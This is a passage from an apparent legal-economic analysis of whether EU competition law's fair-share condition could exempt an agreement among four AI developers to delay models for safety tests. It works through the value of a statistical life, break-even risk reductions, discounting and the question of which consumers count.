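The two lowest rows describe the same market. If only the firms that buy access count as users, they make up 0.2% of the EU population, even with each firm counted as one person. If users include everyone who buys something from those firms, such as the dentist with her booking software, the share might be 89%. The higher figure has a sound basis because indirect customers are consumers too, but the developers would have to trace millions of sales to prove it.

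These differences arise even though the tests, the models and the danger stay the same. An agreement that delays one model by two months would involve 33% of the EU population in the chatbot market but 1% in the market for coding agents. If this proportion decided the outcome, whether programmers' own survival counts as a benefit to them might depend on whether they can substitute a chatbot for a coding agent. The proportion of users who benefit stays close to 100% in every row, which is another reason to prefer that measure.

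A company benefits only through its business. That is enough to make it a beneficiary, but the developers should say so when they define who benefits.

### Four hazards

The tests might reduce several kinds of harm, and the overlap between users and the people protected differs greatly from one kind to another. The table is based on an assumed EU-wide chatbot market with 150 million users. The power grid belongs to a country of ten million people, a third of whom are users, and the agreement on working conditions protects 100,000 data labellers outside the EU.

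| Hazard | Beneficiaries | Users who benefit | Beneficiaries who are users | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 8 billion | 100% | 1.9% | Fuel |
| Engineered pandemic | Nearly 8 billion | Nearly 100% | 1.9% | Fuel |
| Attack on one country's power grid | 10 million | 2.2% | 33% | Depends on how the parties define the risk |
| Harm to data labellers outside the EU | 100,000 | About 0% | About 0% | Cotton |

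#### Human extinction

Extinction risk resembles the fuel case because people who buy the product also face the danger. Drivers breathe the same air as their neighbours, and chatbot subscribers would die with everyone else. The overlap is more complete for extinction, since a driver might live in the countryside and pollute only the city, while every chatbot user belongs to the group the agreement protects.

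A lower risk of extinction is the most widely dispersed benefit possible. If footnote 409 means that most beneficiaries must be users, this benefit could never count, even though it is the one benefit every user is certain to receive. That result is strange enough to cast doubt on the reading. Including people not yet born would disperse the benefit further, but the footnote on future benefits raises separate questions about them.

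#### An engineered pandemic

The case of a pandemic is nearly as clear, provided that the authority assesses the risk before an outbreak. Everyone who could catch the disease benefits when the chance of an outbreak falls, including the many who would have escaped it or recovered. If the authority instead tried to count the people whose lives the tests would save, it would find a scattered minority whom nobody could identify. The benefit would then be dispersed in the narrower sense, and the overlap might look small.

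The first approach is right, because users benefit from the agreement through a lower risk. People value this protection before they know whether they will need it, just as a household values a fire brigade it never calls. The developers should therefore describe the benefit as a reduction in each person's risk rather than as a number of deaths avoided.

The average user may still gain less than the average inhabitant, for example if the disease is most dangerous to the old and users are mostly young. This would reduce the value of the users' share, but they would remain part of the group that benefits.

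#### An attack on a country's power grid

The power grid example reverses the two proportions. A third of the ten million people protected are users, or about 3.3 million, but they make up only 2.2% of the EU's 150 million users. The other 146.7 million wait two months for the new model and receive no protection in return. The case is poor on both measures, and very poor on the share of users protected, which is the measure that fits the purpose of the rule.

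A claim based on protecting Portugal's grid could still succeed in two situations. First, the relevant market might be national, for example because the product works only in the country's language, so that all its users live in the country whose grid is protected. Second, nobody might know in advance which country an attacker will choose. If tests make models less useful for attacking any grid, users in all 27 member states face a lower risk, and nearly 100% of users benefit. The developers must describe the benefit and the beneficiaries clearly, and their description may decide the case. "Fewer successful attacks on European power grids" is a much better claim than "protection of Portugal's grid", as long as the evidence supports it.

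#### Harm to data labellers

Companies that train AI models pay people to label text and images, including violent or disturbing material. The four developers might agree to buy labels only from contractors that limit workers' exposure to such material, provide counselling and pay a minimum wage. If the workers live in Kenya and the relevant market is the EU, the benefit goes entirely to people who are not users in that market.

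Better treatment of data labellers is almost exactly like the cotton case, because the improvement happens where the work is done and the buyers live elsewhere. It can count only to the extent that users would pay more for a model whose makers treat labellers well. Even a worldwide market would change little. Labellers who use a chatbot would then count as users, but they would still be a tiny fraction of all users.

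Of the four agreements, this one best fits the chapter's definition of sustainability. Human rights and a living income are on the European Commission's list, whereas extinction could be covered only by the general wording about future generations. The definition and the overlap test therefore favour different agreements, and one that fits the definition closely may still produce no collective benefit that counts under Article 101(3).

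The labellers' agreement may not need an exemption. In paragraph 601 the Commission considers clothing companies that agree to buy only from producers who pay a minimum wage. Textile workers' wages rise by 20% on average, but they are such a small part of the cost of a shirt sold in Europe that its price would rise by 2% at most. Surveys find no significant change in clothing prices, and the Commission concludes that Article 101(1) does not apply. If labelling is a similarly small part of the cost of a subscription, and the developers do not delay their models, users suffer no appreciable harm and need no compensation. The two-month delay cannot avoid the fair-share condition in this way, because having to wait harms users.

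## How large the users' own benefit must be

Even if an authority agrees that nearly all users share in the protection, the four developers must still show that it is worth enough to them. For the average user, the European Commission's requirement of full compensation becomes:

**u + n + r × V ≥ h**

Here *u* is the use value of the safer product, *n* is what the user would pay to protect others, *r* is the cut in the user's own risk of death, *V* is the value of a statistical life, and *h* is the harm from the delay and any higher price. Everything except *r* is in euros.

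In the earlier example with ten million users, each user's own protection was worth €6. If a statistical life is worth €4 million, €6 corresponds to a reduction of about 1 in 670,000 in each user's risk of death.

The formula leaves out some gains. Preventing an attack on the power grid also spares people injuries, spoiled food and lost wages. The developers could add these gains to the left side of the formula if they can put a value on them.

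Companies' losses from the delay, minus any gains they make, also count towards *h*. A net loss of €1 billion in a market of 100 million people adds €10 to the harm per person.

### What a statistical life is worth

Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay €40 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €4 million to prevent one death on average, without knowing in advance whose. That sum is the value of a statistical life, but it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die.

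Economists estimate the value from surveys and from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* gathered more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. It based its recommended values on about 2,400 of them, from 2009 to 2023.

For the EU, the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives an average of $8.4 million in 2022 prices, or roughly €8 million. The OECD's previous figure, from 2012, is only $5.1 million when adjusted for inflation and income growth. The OECD attributes the remaining gap to newer data and better methods, which gives some idea of how uncertain any single figure is.

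Full compensation concerns what users gain and lose as a group, so the right figure here is the average value, not a median household's, which would be 88% of it. A single value is a good fit for a market that covers the whole EU. The OECD accepts one for policies that EU countries share, although it normally scales the value by each country's income, which would make the same protection worth less to a Bulgarian subscriber than to a Danish one. The OECD also advises against adjusting for age or cause of death, so a death in an AI catastrophe would count the same as a death on the road.

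### The break-even cut in risk

To avoid flattering the agreement, the following calculation values a statistical life at €4 million, about half the OECD's figure. It assumes 100 million users in an EU of 450 million people. The new model would be worth €20 a month more to each user than the old one, so a two-month delay costs €40. Use value and non-use value are zero. Users then break even when the cut in risk is:

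**€40 ÷ €4,000,000 = 1 in 100,000**

This result does not depend on the number of users, because total gains and losses both grow with it. The users lose €4 billion in total, and the tests must save 1,000 of them on average.

If benefits to everyone in the EU count, the loss is still €4 billion and the tests must still save 1,000 people, but out of 450 million. The tests then need to cut the average risk of death by only 1 in 450,000.

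The next table shows the break-even cut for users alone under other assumptions. The harm is €20 a month in the first four rows, and the last row is for users who depend heavily on new models.

| Delay | Harm per user | Life valued at €2 million | €4 million | €8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €20 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 2 months | €40 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
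| 6 months | €120 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 12 months | €240 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 2 months, heavy users | €400 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The harm may grow faster than the delay, and it recurs with every release. If the developers release three models a year, users lose €120 a year, and each round of tests must cut the risk by a further 1 in 100,000.

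### Shared protection and divided savings

An agreement that saves money works differently. Suppose that the developers saved €4 billion and divided it equally among the EU's 450 million inhabitants. Each person would receive just under €9, so the users, who lost €40 each, would still be about €31 short. They could break even only if the saving were larger or they received a larger share than other people.

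A lower risk of catastrophe protects each person without reducing anyone else's protection. If the tests cut everyone's risk by 1 in 100,000, each user receives protection worth €40, and so does each non-user. The total benefit within the EU is €18 billion. Users receive 22% of it, or €4 billion, which exactly offsets their loss. If the tests also protect the rest of the world, users make up little more than 1% of the people protected, but they are no worse off than before.

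The developers cannot make up a shortfall by giving their customers more of the safety benefit. If the protection is worth only €30 to each user, the developers must shorten the wait, improve the product or cut the price by €10.

### Who counts, and how large the risk is

Whether an authority counts only users or everyone in the EU affects the outcome only if the reduction in risk is between 1 in 450,000 and 1 in 100,000. A smaller reduction fails and a larger one passes whichever group the authority counts. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 4.5 because the EU's population is 4.5 times the number of users. In a market for coding agents with five million users, they would differ by a factor of 90.

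Estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of 4.5. Shulman and Thornley, whose argument appears below, use an estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI over a century. The economist Charles Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade and considers values from 0% to 2%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk over 18 months. That falls to 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In a milder version, the same regime lowers the risk from 25% to 10%. These numbers are illustrative, and the regime is much stricter than two months of tests.

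In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a case closer to the four developers' delay, in which a lab stops advancing its models for a while but continues its safety research. Under Gan's formula, a two-month pause at the start of the same scenario lowers the risk from 75% to about 69%. That cut of six percentage points is 6,000 times what users need to break even. But if the safety research achieves nothing, the pause raises the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, because the existing models remain in use for longer. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

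The table below shows how much of the risk the tests must remove for different initial levels of risk, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Risk without the tests | Share to remove if only users count | Share to remove if everyone in the EU counts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.004% | 0.0009% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.001% | 100% | 22% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% needs to believe only that the tests remove a thousandth of it to accept the agreement. Someone who puts it at one in a million will reject the agreement whichever group's benefits count, because even removing the whole risk would not be enough. Most disagreements about such an agreement will therefore be about the facts of AI, and whose benefits legally count will matter in a fairly narrow range of cases.

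### What people alive today would pay to prevent a catastrophe

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley similarly ask whether American taxpayers' own gain covers the cost when the US government pays to make the whole world safer.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They draw on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is then 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. Fewer than nine billion people are alive, so each person's chance of being killed if one occurs is at least five in nine. An American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

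Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They value this benefit as follows:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by five ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
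2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit comfortably exceeds the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of $517 billion also covers the cost. With assumptions the authors consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points and a value of $11.8 million per life, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

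Americans make up less than 4% of the people this package would protect, yet the safety they gain is worth more than they pay. AI users could be in the same position. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many versions of the present world that fit the evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible, but it has not been measured. They also allot at most $10 billion to AI, so their result gives little direct support to any particular AI test.

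In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones works out how much a purely selfish person would spend on safety. He starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a 0.3% risk of death. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. They spend on safety until another dollar spent on it would benefit them no more than a dollar of consumption.

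In a rough calculation, Jones supposes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its size, that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers (0.01 × 1% × 180) implies that spending about 1.8% of economic output on safety would be worthwhile.

The full model assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that part. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output each year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. Likewise, a high value of life cannot justify the four developers' tests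 if they barely reduce the risk.

Jones values a life at $10 million, so reducing the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $100 to each person, more than twice the €40 that users lose. Jones's main results count only people's own survival and ignore future generations, which suits a test of whether present users are compensated.

### Later medical advances

The €40 covers the inconvenience of using an older model for two months. If better AI eventually helps to cure diseases, the delay could also lead to deaths, including among users. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful system might prevent many of those deaths. Waiting harms the elderly and the gravely ill most.

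At that rate, about ten million people die in two months, or 1 in 800 of the world's population. Suppose AI would eventually halve death rates and the agreement postpones this by two months. The average person's risk of death then rises by about 1 in 1,600. At €4 million per life, this costs each user €2,500, compared with the original €40. The tests would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 60 times as much as before. A higher value of life would hardly help, because it raises the loss along with the gain.

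Even if AI would lower death rates by only 1%, postponing this for two months would cost each user €50. That would bring the total harm to €90 and raise the break-even cut in risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 44,000.

In slides on AI and the economy, Jones (2025) argues that each person cares about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. He calculates that a rather cautious person who would accept at most about a 2% risk for faster economic growth would accept a 25% risk if AI also halved death rates.

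The developers can reply that a later release does not necessarily mean later cures. Medical trials take years whatever model a laboratory uses, and researchers might do other work during the two months. But if the developers count protection from a pandemic as a benefit, which users receive outside the market for AI services, they cannot fairly exclude medical benefits that users would also receive outside it. An authority should ask for similar evidence for both.

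Bostrom's argument also counts less against this agreement than it first appears to. He finds that launching at once is usually best when the risk is low, although a delay of a couple of months can be worthwhile if safety work progresses exceptionally fast. When the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is roughly when the four developers would run their tests. He warns, however, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

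Delay also deprives customers of services, and Gan estimates this loss for the AI Futures Project's scenario. In the plan that loses the least, of the kind Gan studies, a lab puts all its computing power into safety research for 7.5 months and then resumes development with a larger safety effort. The risk of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of their AI services over five years, but about half of the value over the first two years. The two percentages describe nearly the same loss, because most of it comes early and services are worth far more later. An authority should therefore ask for the harm in euros and the period it covers, since a company could make the same harm look small by averaging it over enough years.

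### Very small and very large risks

The break-even calculation assumes that someone who would pay €400 to cut a risk by 1 in 10,000 would pay €40 to cut it by 1 in 100,000. A sceptical economist might object that nobody knows what people would pay for the smaller cut, since studies often ask about changes of around 1 in 10,000, as Shulman and Thornley note. Some people may treat the smaller cut as zero, while others may pay almost as much for it as for the larger one.

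This is a good reason not to take the threshold as exact. But even if the true value were only a tenth as high, at €400,000 per life, the break-even cut would be 1 in 10,000, which is still a hundredth of the 1% risk in Jones's model. The size of AI risk is much more uncertain than the value of life.

The Dutch authority's economists used standard values to price cleaner air in the Chicken of Tomorrow case, so the approach would not be new.

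Standard values per life are more misleading for large risks. At €4 million per life, the fall from 75% to 8% in Gan's scenario would be worth €2.7 million to each user, far more than most people could ever pay. Even the $100,000 that Jones calculates for avoiding a 1% risk exceeds average annual output per person in the United States, about $85,000. His full model deals with this by making each further dollar harder to give up. The developers should not multiply a large claimed cut in risk by €4 million and present the result as users' gain. They only need to show that the gain exceeds €40.

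### Extinction as a sum of deaths

Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from risks that kill people separately, such as accidents at work. Extinction would kill everyone at once, including the user's children, and end everything people hope will continue after them. Adding up individual deaths seems to miss much of what makes extinction terrible. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic of Bostrom's paper argued that such sums assume away almost all the moral and practical problems.

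The criticism is correct about the total loss, but full compensation requires only that the users' gains make up for their losses. A user's own survival is one of those gains whether or not anyone else survives. If users would also pay to protect their children or humanity, this belongs under non-use value and would make the agreement easier to justify, so an estimate of their benefit that leaves it out is a minimum.

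Some people may also especially dread certain kinds of death. Shulman and Thornley suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths from a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, because US and British authorities have recommended a higher value for cancer deaths. The OECD found higher values in studies that covered cancer, but did not think the evidence was good enough to recommend an adjustment. The ordinary value would be easier for the developers to defend.

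A shared catastrophe changes what the average means. If the risk is of separate accidents, cutting each user's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 would save close to 1,000 of 100 million users. If the risk is extinction, the tests would almost certainly save nobody, but there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that they would save all 100 million. Each user's risk falls by the same amount in both cases.

### Users who lose heavily

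Under the group-average rule, the agreement can pass even if some users lose far more than €40. Suppose that one million users lose €2,000 each, perhaps because they run businesses that depend on the latest model, while the other 99 million lose about €20 each. If a court instead required a gain for each category of user, as the stricter reading of *European Superleague* would, the tests would have to cut the risk by 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the reduction needed under the group-average rule. The choice between the two readings can therefore matter far more than whether non-users count.

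Gravely ill users could lose the most. Someone with an even chance of dying within a year has about an 11% chance of dying within two months. If the new model would have led to an immediate cure, a two-month delay costs that person about €440,000, valuing a life at €4 million, which is more than any realistic cut in the risk of catastrophe could make up for.

The average harm includes these patients as long as the developers count them. Only 10,000 of them among 100 million users would add €44 to the average and more than double it. Immediate cures will be rare, but a few thousand cases are enough to change the result, so an estimate based only on what ordinary subscribers would pay for a faster release could be badly wrong. The developers could reduce the problem by letting hospitals use the new model under supervision during the two months. This would help the patients with most to lose,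 and the agreement would not have to reduce risk by as much.

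## Benefits to people in the future

Users lose their €40 during the two months of delay, but some of the protection they get in return may arrive decades later. A lasting reduction in risk would also protect people who do not use AI yet, people who never will, and people not yet born.

People who benefit in the future fall into three groups. The first is today's users, such as a subscriber who is 30 now and will be 60 in 2056, and their future gains count at a discount. The second is people who enter the market later, such as a ten-year-old who starts paying for an AI service at 18, and their gains may count. The third is everyone else, whose gains do not count because they will never buy an AI service or will live so far in the future that no authority could predict what they will buy.

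### Today's users in later life

Under paragraph 87 of the European Commission's 2004 guidance, a delay between the harm and the benefits does not in itself rule out an exemption, even if the agreement does only harm at first. But the longer the delay, the larger the benefits must be, because they must also compensate consumers for what they lose while they wait. Under paragraph 88, the parties must also discount future gains, because a gain in the future is worth less than the same gain today. The Commission repeated both rules for sustainability agreements in section 9.4.3.4 of the 2023 Guidelines.

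The two rules make separate demands on the four developers. With three releases a year costing each user €120, protection that begins only after two years would leave users €240 behind before it started. Discounting then shrinks the protection itself. At an annual rate *d*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth today:

**B ÷ (1 + d)^t**

At a discount rate of 3% a year, €100 of benefit is worth about €41 today if it arrives in 30 years and about €5 if it arrives in 100. To make up for a single loss of €40 now, users would need protection worth €54 in ten years or €97 in 30. If a statistical life is valued at €4 million, the cut in the risk of death needed to break even rises from 1 in 100,000 for immediate protection to 1 in 74,000 for protection in ten years, or 1 in 41,000 for protection in 30.

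The developers should not discount the same benefit twice. If users say in a survey what they would pay today to lower their risk of death in 2046, their answers already account for the wait. The developers need to discount only if they value the protection as of the year it arrives.

### Which rate to use

A small change in the discount rate makes little difference over ten years but a very large one over a hundred. The table shows what €100 of future benefit is worth today.

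| Annual rate | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| 1.4% | €87 | €66 | €25 |
| 3% | €74 | €41 | €5 |
| 5.5% | €59 | €20 | €0.47 |

The rates of 1.4% and 5.5% come from a dispute about climate change. Economists often build a discount rate from two parts. The first reflects how much less a benefit counts because it comes later. The second reflects growth, since an extra euro does less for people who are richer. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set the first part at 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. He saw no other reason to give people less weight because they are born later. Adding 1.3% for growth gave him a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus answered that the rate should match what people earn on investments, and used about 5.5%. On his view, a society that accepts a lower return on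 climate policy misses better ways of helping its descendants.

The Commission's 2004 guidance is closer to Nordhaus, because it bases the rate on inflation and lost interest. Inflation drops out if the parties state all benefits in today's prices. Discounting for lost interest makes good sense when the same person pays now and benefits later. A user who invests €41 at 3% will have €100 in 30 years, so the two sums are equivalent to her. It makes less sense when one person pays and another benefits, because although today's users could in theory invest their €40 for the people of 2126, nobody expects them to.

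The allowance for growth also fits safety poorly. Richer people may benefit less from another euro, but they usually pay more to avoid the same risk. If the value of safety rises by 1.5% a year, protection that would be worth €100 today is worth €156 in 30 years. Discounted at 3%, its present value is €64, compared with €41 if its value stayed constant. Over 100 years, the same adjustment raises the present value from €5 to €23. Paragraph 88 does not prevent this adjustment, since the Commission requires the parties to discount the future value of a gain but not to assume that the value stays constant.

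Very low discount rates are also awkward, because at 0% almost any present sacrifice would pass if its tiny benefit lasted long enough. A gain of one cent a year per user would make up for the €40 after 4,000 years. At 3%, one cent a year for ever is worth only about 33 cents today.

The authority's time horizon can matter more than the discount rate. Inderst and Thomas (2022) point out in *Prospective Welfare Analysis* that merger analysis usually stops at about four years because forecasts become less reliable. If the tests lower each user's risk of death by 1 in a million every year, the protection is worth €4 a year to each user. Discounted at 3%, this comes to about €15 over four years and passes €40 only in the thirteenth year. The agreement would therefore fail under a four-year limit, even though most of the users who bore the delay would still be alive to benefit in year thirteen.

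### The footnote on future benefits

In a footnote to its test for collective benefits, the European Commission accepts future benefits "to the extent that they will accrue to consumers in the relevant market". This condition excludes people who will never use AI, however much they gain. The exclusion looks deliberate, because the Commission acknowledges elsewhere in the chapter that lower pollution may benefit society in the future.

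The footnote does not settle whether a benefit counts when it goes to a ten-year-old who becomes a customer in eight years. She will be a consumer in the relevant market when she benefits, but she was not one when the developers delayed their models. The answer depends on whether "consumers in the relevant market" means the people harmed today or a group whose members change over time.

The argument for a changing class, which Inderst and Thomas develop, runs as follows:

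1. An authority judges an agreement by its later effects, which may last for years.
2. Over those years some customers die or leave, and others enter the market.
3. The authority therefore cannot be comparing gains and losses for a fixed list of people. It compares them for everyone who is a customer at some point in the period.
4. The overall effect on this group must be favourable, but not every member has to gain.
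5. Later members' gains can therefore make up for earlier members' losses.

In the standard example, a joint research agreement between competitors weakens price competition now and improves the product in a few years. The first customers pay more and get nothing extra, but Inderst and Thomas explain that the agreement can still qualify for exemption because of its overall benefit across the period.

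The Commission's example of the safer tyre, which reaches the market three years early but costs 5% more, also supports counting gains to future consumers. Someone who buys a first car in year five pays the higher price for a tyre that would have been on sale by then anyway. The Commission thinks the agreement probably passes, even though early buyers gain and later buyers lose. If early gains can justify a loss to people who were not yet in the market, it is hard to see why later gains could never justify a loss to people already in it.

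The argument for counting only the people harmed is shorter:

1. The fair-share condition requires compensation for the harm that a restriction causes to consumers.
2. A gain compensates people only if they receive it themselves.
3. Someone who enters the market in 2046 did not bear a delay in 2026.
4. Her gain therefore compensates nobody.

The argument's best support is the wording of the 2023 test, which requires the benefits to compensate consumers "for the harm that they suffer". Its weak point is the second premise, because if that were true of individuals, *Asnef-Equifax* would be wrong. In that case, the Court of Justice let careful borrowers' gains outweigh risky borrowers' losses.

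A defender could reply that the Spanish borrowers were at least all in the market at the same time, and that the Commission requires "substantially the same" consumers when it compares two markets. Inderst and Thomas answer that this requirement stops an authority from offsetting harm to one market's customers with benefits to another's, and was never meant to distinguish between customers of the same type at different dates. They suspect it exists mainly to keep the analysis manageable.

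One possible compromise is to consider how many of the users who pay will still be alive to benefit. If users' ages are evenly spread and everyone lives to 80, one user in eighty dies each year and a new user replaces them. Of the original users, 95% are still alive after four years, 63% after 30 years and none after 80. Over a few years, the people who pay and the people who gain are substantially the same on any reading, and an authority can ignore the difference. Over a century, the people who pay receive none of the benefit, even if they and the people who gain are called one group.

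Treating consumers as a class also assumes that the market lasts. Inderst and Thomas say that a market usually stays the same over time, which is reasonable for fish or tyres. But AI services change so quickly that the market for coding agents may not exist in 2046, and in that case an authority could not say who its consumers would be.

Delay may disadvantage later users too. If a two-month delay now makes every later model two months late, the ten-year-old will start with an older model than she would otherwise have had. Developers who count her protection as a benefit must also count that loss.

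Taken too literally, the class reading could exclude even people who bore the delay. A user who bears it in 2026 and cancels his subscription in 2030 is no longer a consumer in the market when the tests protect him in 2050. He should still count, because the fair-share condition exists to compensate people like him. A sounder approach is to count today's users for as long as they live, and new users for as long as the authority can forecast the market with some confidence.

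### What later customers would pay

Inderst, an economist, and Thomas, a competition lawyer, want authorities to go further and take into account that what customers value may change. In their example, fishing companies agree on a standard that protects endangered species and raises the price of fish. Today's shoppers care too little about biodiversity for the standard to be worth the higher price to them. Later shoppers, who know more about the damage, might be willing to pay it, but by then the species could be extinct.

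In a hypothetical example, the standard adds €1 to the price, and shoppers value it at 70 cents today and €1.60 in ten years. Today's shopper loses 30 cents. The later shopper gains 60 cents, which is worth about 45 cents today when discounted at 3% a year. If the number of purchases is the same at both dates, there is a net gain of about 15 cents per pair of purchases.

Inderst and Thomas limit their proposal in several ways. The harm must be at least partly irreversible, so that customers cannot simply choose the better product later. The parties must be able to forecast the change in preferences reliably. They may agree only on a minimum standard, which leaves each company free to do more. Inderst and Thomas intend the proposal mainly for close cases, in which present customers fall slightly short of breaking even.

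The four developers could meet most of these limits, because a permanent catastrophe is irreversible and a common set of tests does not stop anyone from testing more strictly. It is harder to forecast how much future customers will value safety. One method is to compare age groups. If younger users value safety more and keep that attitude as they age, the average will rise as they replace older users. Another method is to give survey respondents the information that future customers will probably have. But Inderst and Thomas cite research in which people became less concerned about the environment between 2000 and 2010, and attitudes to AI may be just as changeable.

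The proposal would also count less of the benefit than it first seems to. Inderst and Thomas include what future customers would pay for a more sustainable product, but leave out the direct effect of today's production on those customers' lives. For an AI user in 2046, the proposal would count the extra she would pay for a carefully tested model, but not her protection from a pandemic. The Commission's later acceptance of collective benefits could fill that gap for people who are in the market by then, but not for future people who never become customers. In a companion article, *The Scope and Limitations of Incorporating Externalities in Competition Analysis* (2022), Inderst and Thomas again consider only consumers in the same market, and take no position on whether the law should count benefits to people outside it.

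They also do not settle the discount rate or the time horizon. They observe that the debate about discounting for later generations usually concerns public spending, where a government decides centrally what is fair. Companies that assess their own agreement have no comparable authority to decide how much weight to give people in 2100.

### The Dutch authority's broader view

ACM, the Dutch competition authority, set out a more generous reading of fair share in a September 2021 legal memo. It drew three conclusions from the *Mastercard* and *GlaxoSmithKline* judgments, according to the summary in ACM's *What is a fair share for consumers in Article 101(3) TFEU?*. Benefits outside the market count towards compensating the harmed customers, particularly if largely the same group receives them. Benefits to other consumers also count towards a fair share for consumers overall. The harmed customers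 need only receive appreciable objective advantages, not full compensation.

None of these conclusions mentions future consumers, but they would make the changing-class argument much less important. If a gain to different consumers in a different market can count, a gain to later consumers in the same market should count too. Suppose today's users receive €30 of protection against their €40 loss. On ACM's reading, the €30 is probably an appreciable advantage, and the developers could rely on benefits to later users for the remaining €10. If full compensation is required, the agreement is €10 short unless later users belong to the same class.

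ACM kept to this reading in its 2022 comments on the draft Guidelines. According to Bird & Bird's *Dutch ACM welcomes Commission’s draft guidance on sustainability but remains critical*, it argued that an appreciable objective advantage is enough for consumers, so collective benefits may count towards their fair share. The final Guidelines still require full compensation. Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, had already rejected the broader view. National Law Review's *The Netherlands* quotes her as considering it a fundamental principle that a restriction must not leave the consumers of the product concerned worse off on balance.

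### How much the present rules leave out

A rough model shows how much of the value of preventing human extinction the fair-share condition can take into account. It assumes that, without extinction, the world would have eight billion people at any time for the next thousand years, with ages evenly spread and everyone living to 80. People alive today would then have 40 years left on average. The 100 million users are one in eighty of them. Every year of life counts equally before discounting.

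| Annual rate | Today's users | Other people alive today | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 4% | 96% |
| 1.4% | 0.5% | 39% | 60% |
| 3% | 0.8% | 61% | 38% |

If only today's users count, the rules leave out more than 99% of the value at each of these discount rates. The rate mainly affects whose benefits are left out. At 3%, most of the excluded value goes to people who are alive now but outside the market, such as the farmer in Kenya. Without discounting, nearly all of it goes to people not yet born, and a horizon longer than a thousand years would raise their share further.

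Counting future users as members of the same class adds little. If one person in eighty is always a user, the class accounts for 1.25% of the value at any discount rate, so almost 99% is still left out. Even if everyone in the EU used AI for the whole thousand years, the class's share would be less than 6%. Present users' concern for later generations could add something, but only as much as those users would pay.

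Some philosophers would object to counting people who have not yet been born. The later shoppers in the fishing example will exist whether or not the companies agree on a standard, so the standard can make them better or worse off. After extinction there would be no later people to be worse off, and on these philosophers' view nobody loses anything by never existing. Others reply that good lives have value, even if nobody exists to miss out on them. If the objection is right, the last column of the table should be dropped, but today's users would still receive only 1.25% of the remaining benefits, because only one in 80 people alive is in the market.

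## Arguments for counting benefits to all citizens

If only today's users count, the fair-share condition leaves out more than 99% of the value of preventing human extinction. Some authorities and lawyers would count more of that value. Under the broadest approach, here called the citizen-wide reading, a benefit to anyone in the EU counts towards consumers' fair share, even if that person never buys the product. The four developers' agreement would then pass in the hypothetical group of a hundred people.

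The argument for this reading runs as follows:

1. The Treaty requires a fair share for consumers, which is not the same as breaking even.
2. The EU's institutions must read the competition rules in the light of the Treaties' other aims, including public health, the environment and solidarity between generations.
3. People whose consumption endangers others have a weak claim to compensation when they have to stop.
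4. Users can therefore receive a fair share even if they lose on balance, provided they share in a benefit to society that exceeds the loss.

### What "fair" leaves open

The word "fair" in Article 101(3) is a reasonable starting point for counting benefits to all citizens, because fairness usually depends on who gains, who loses and why. The case law is the main obstacle. In *Asnef-Equifax* the Court of Justice required a favourable overall effect on consumers in the relevant markets, and two British appellate courts refused to let cardholders' gains offset merchants' losses.

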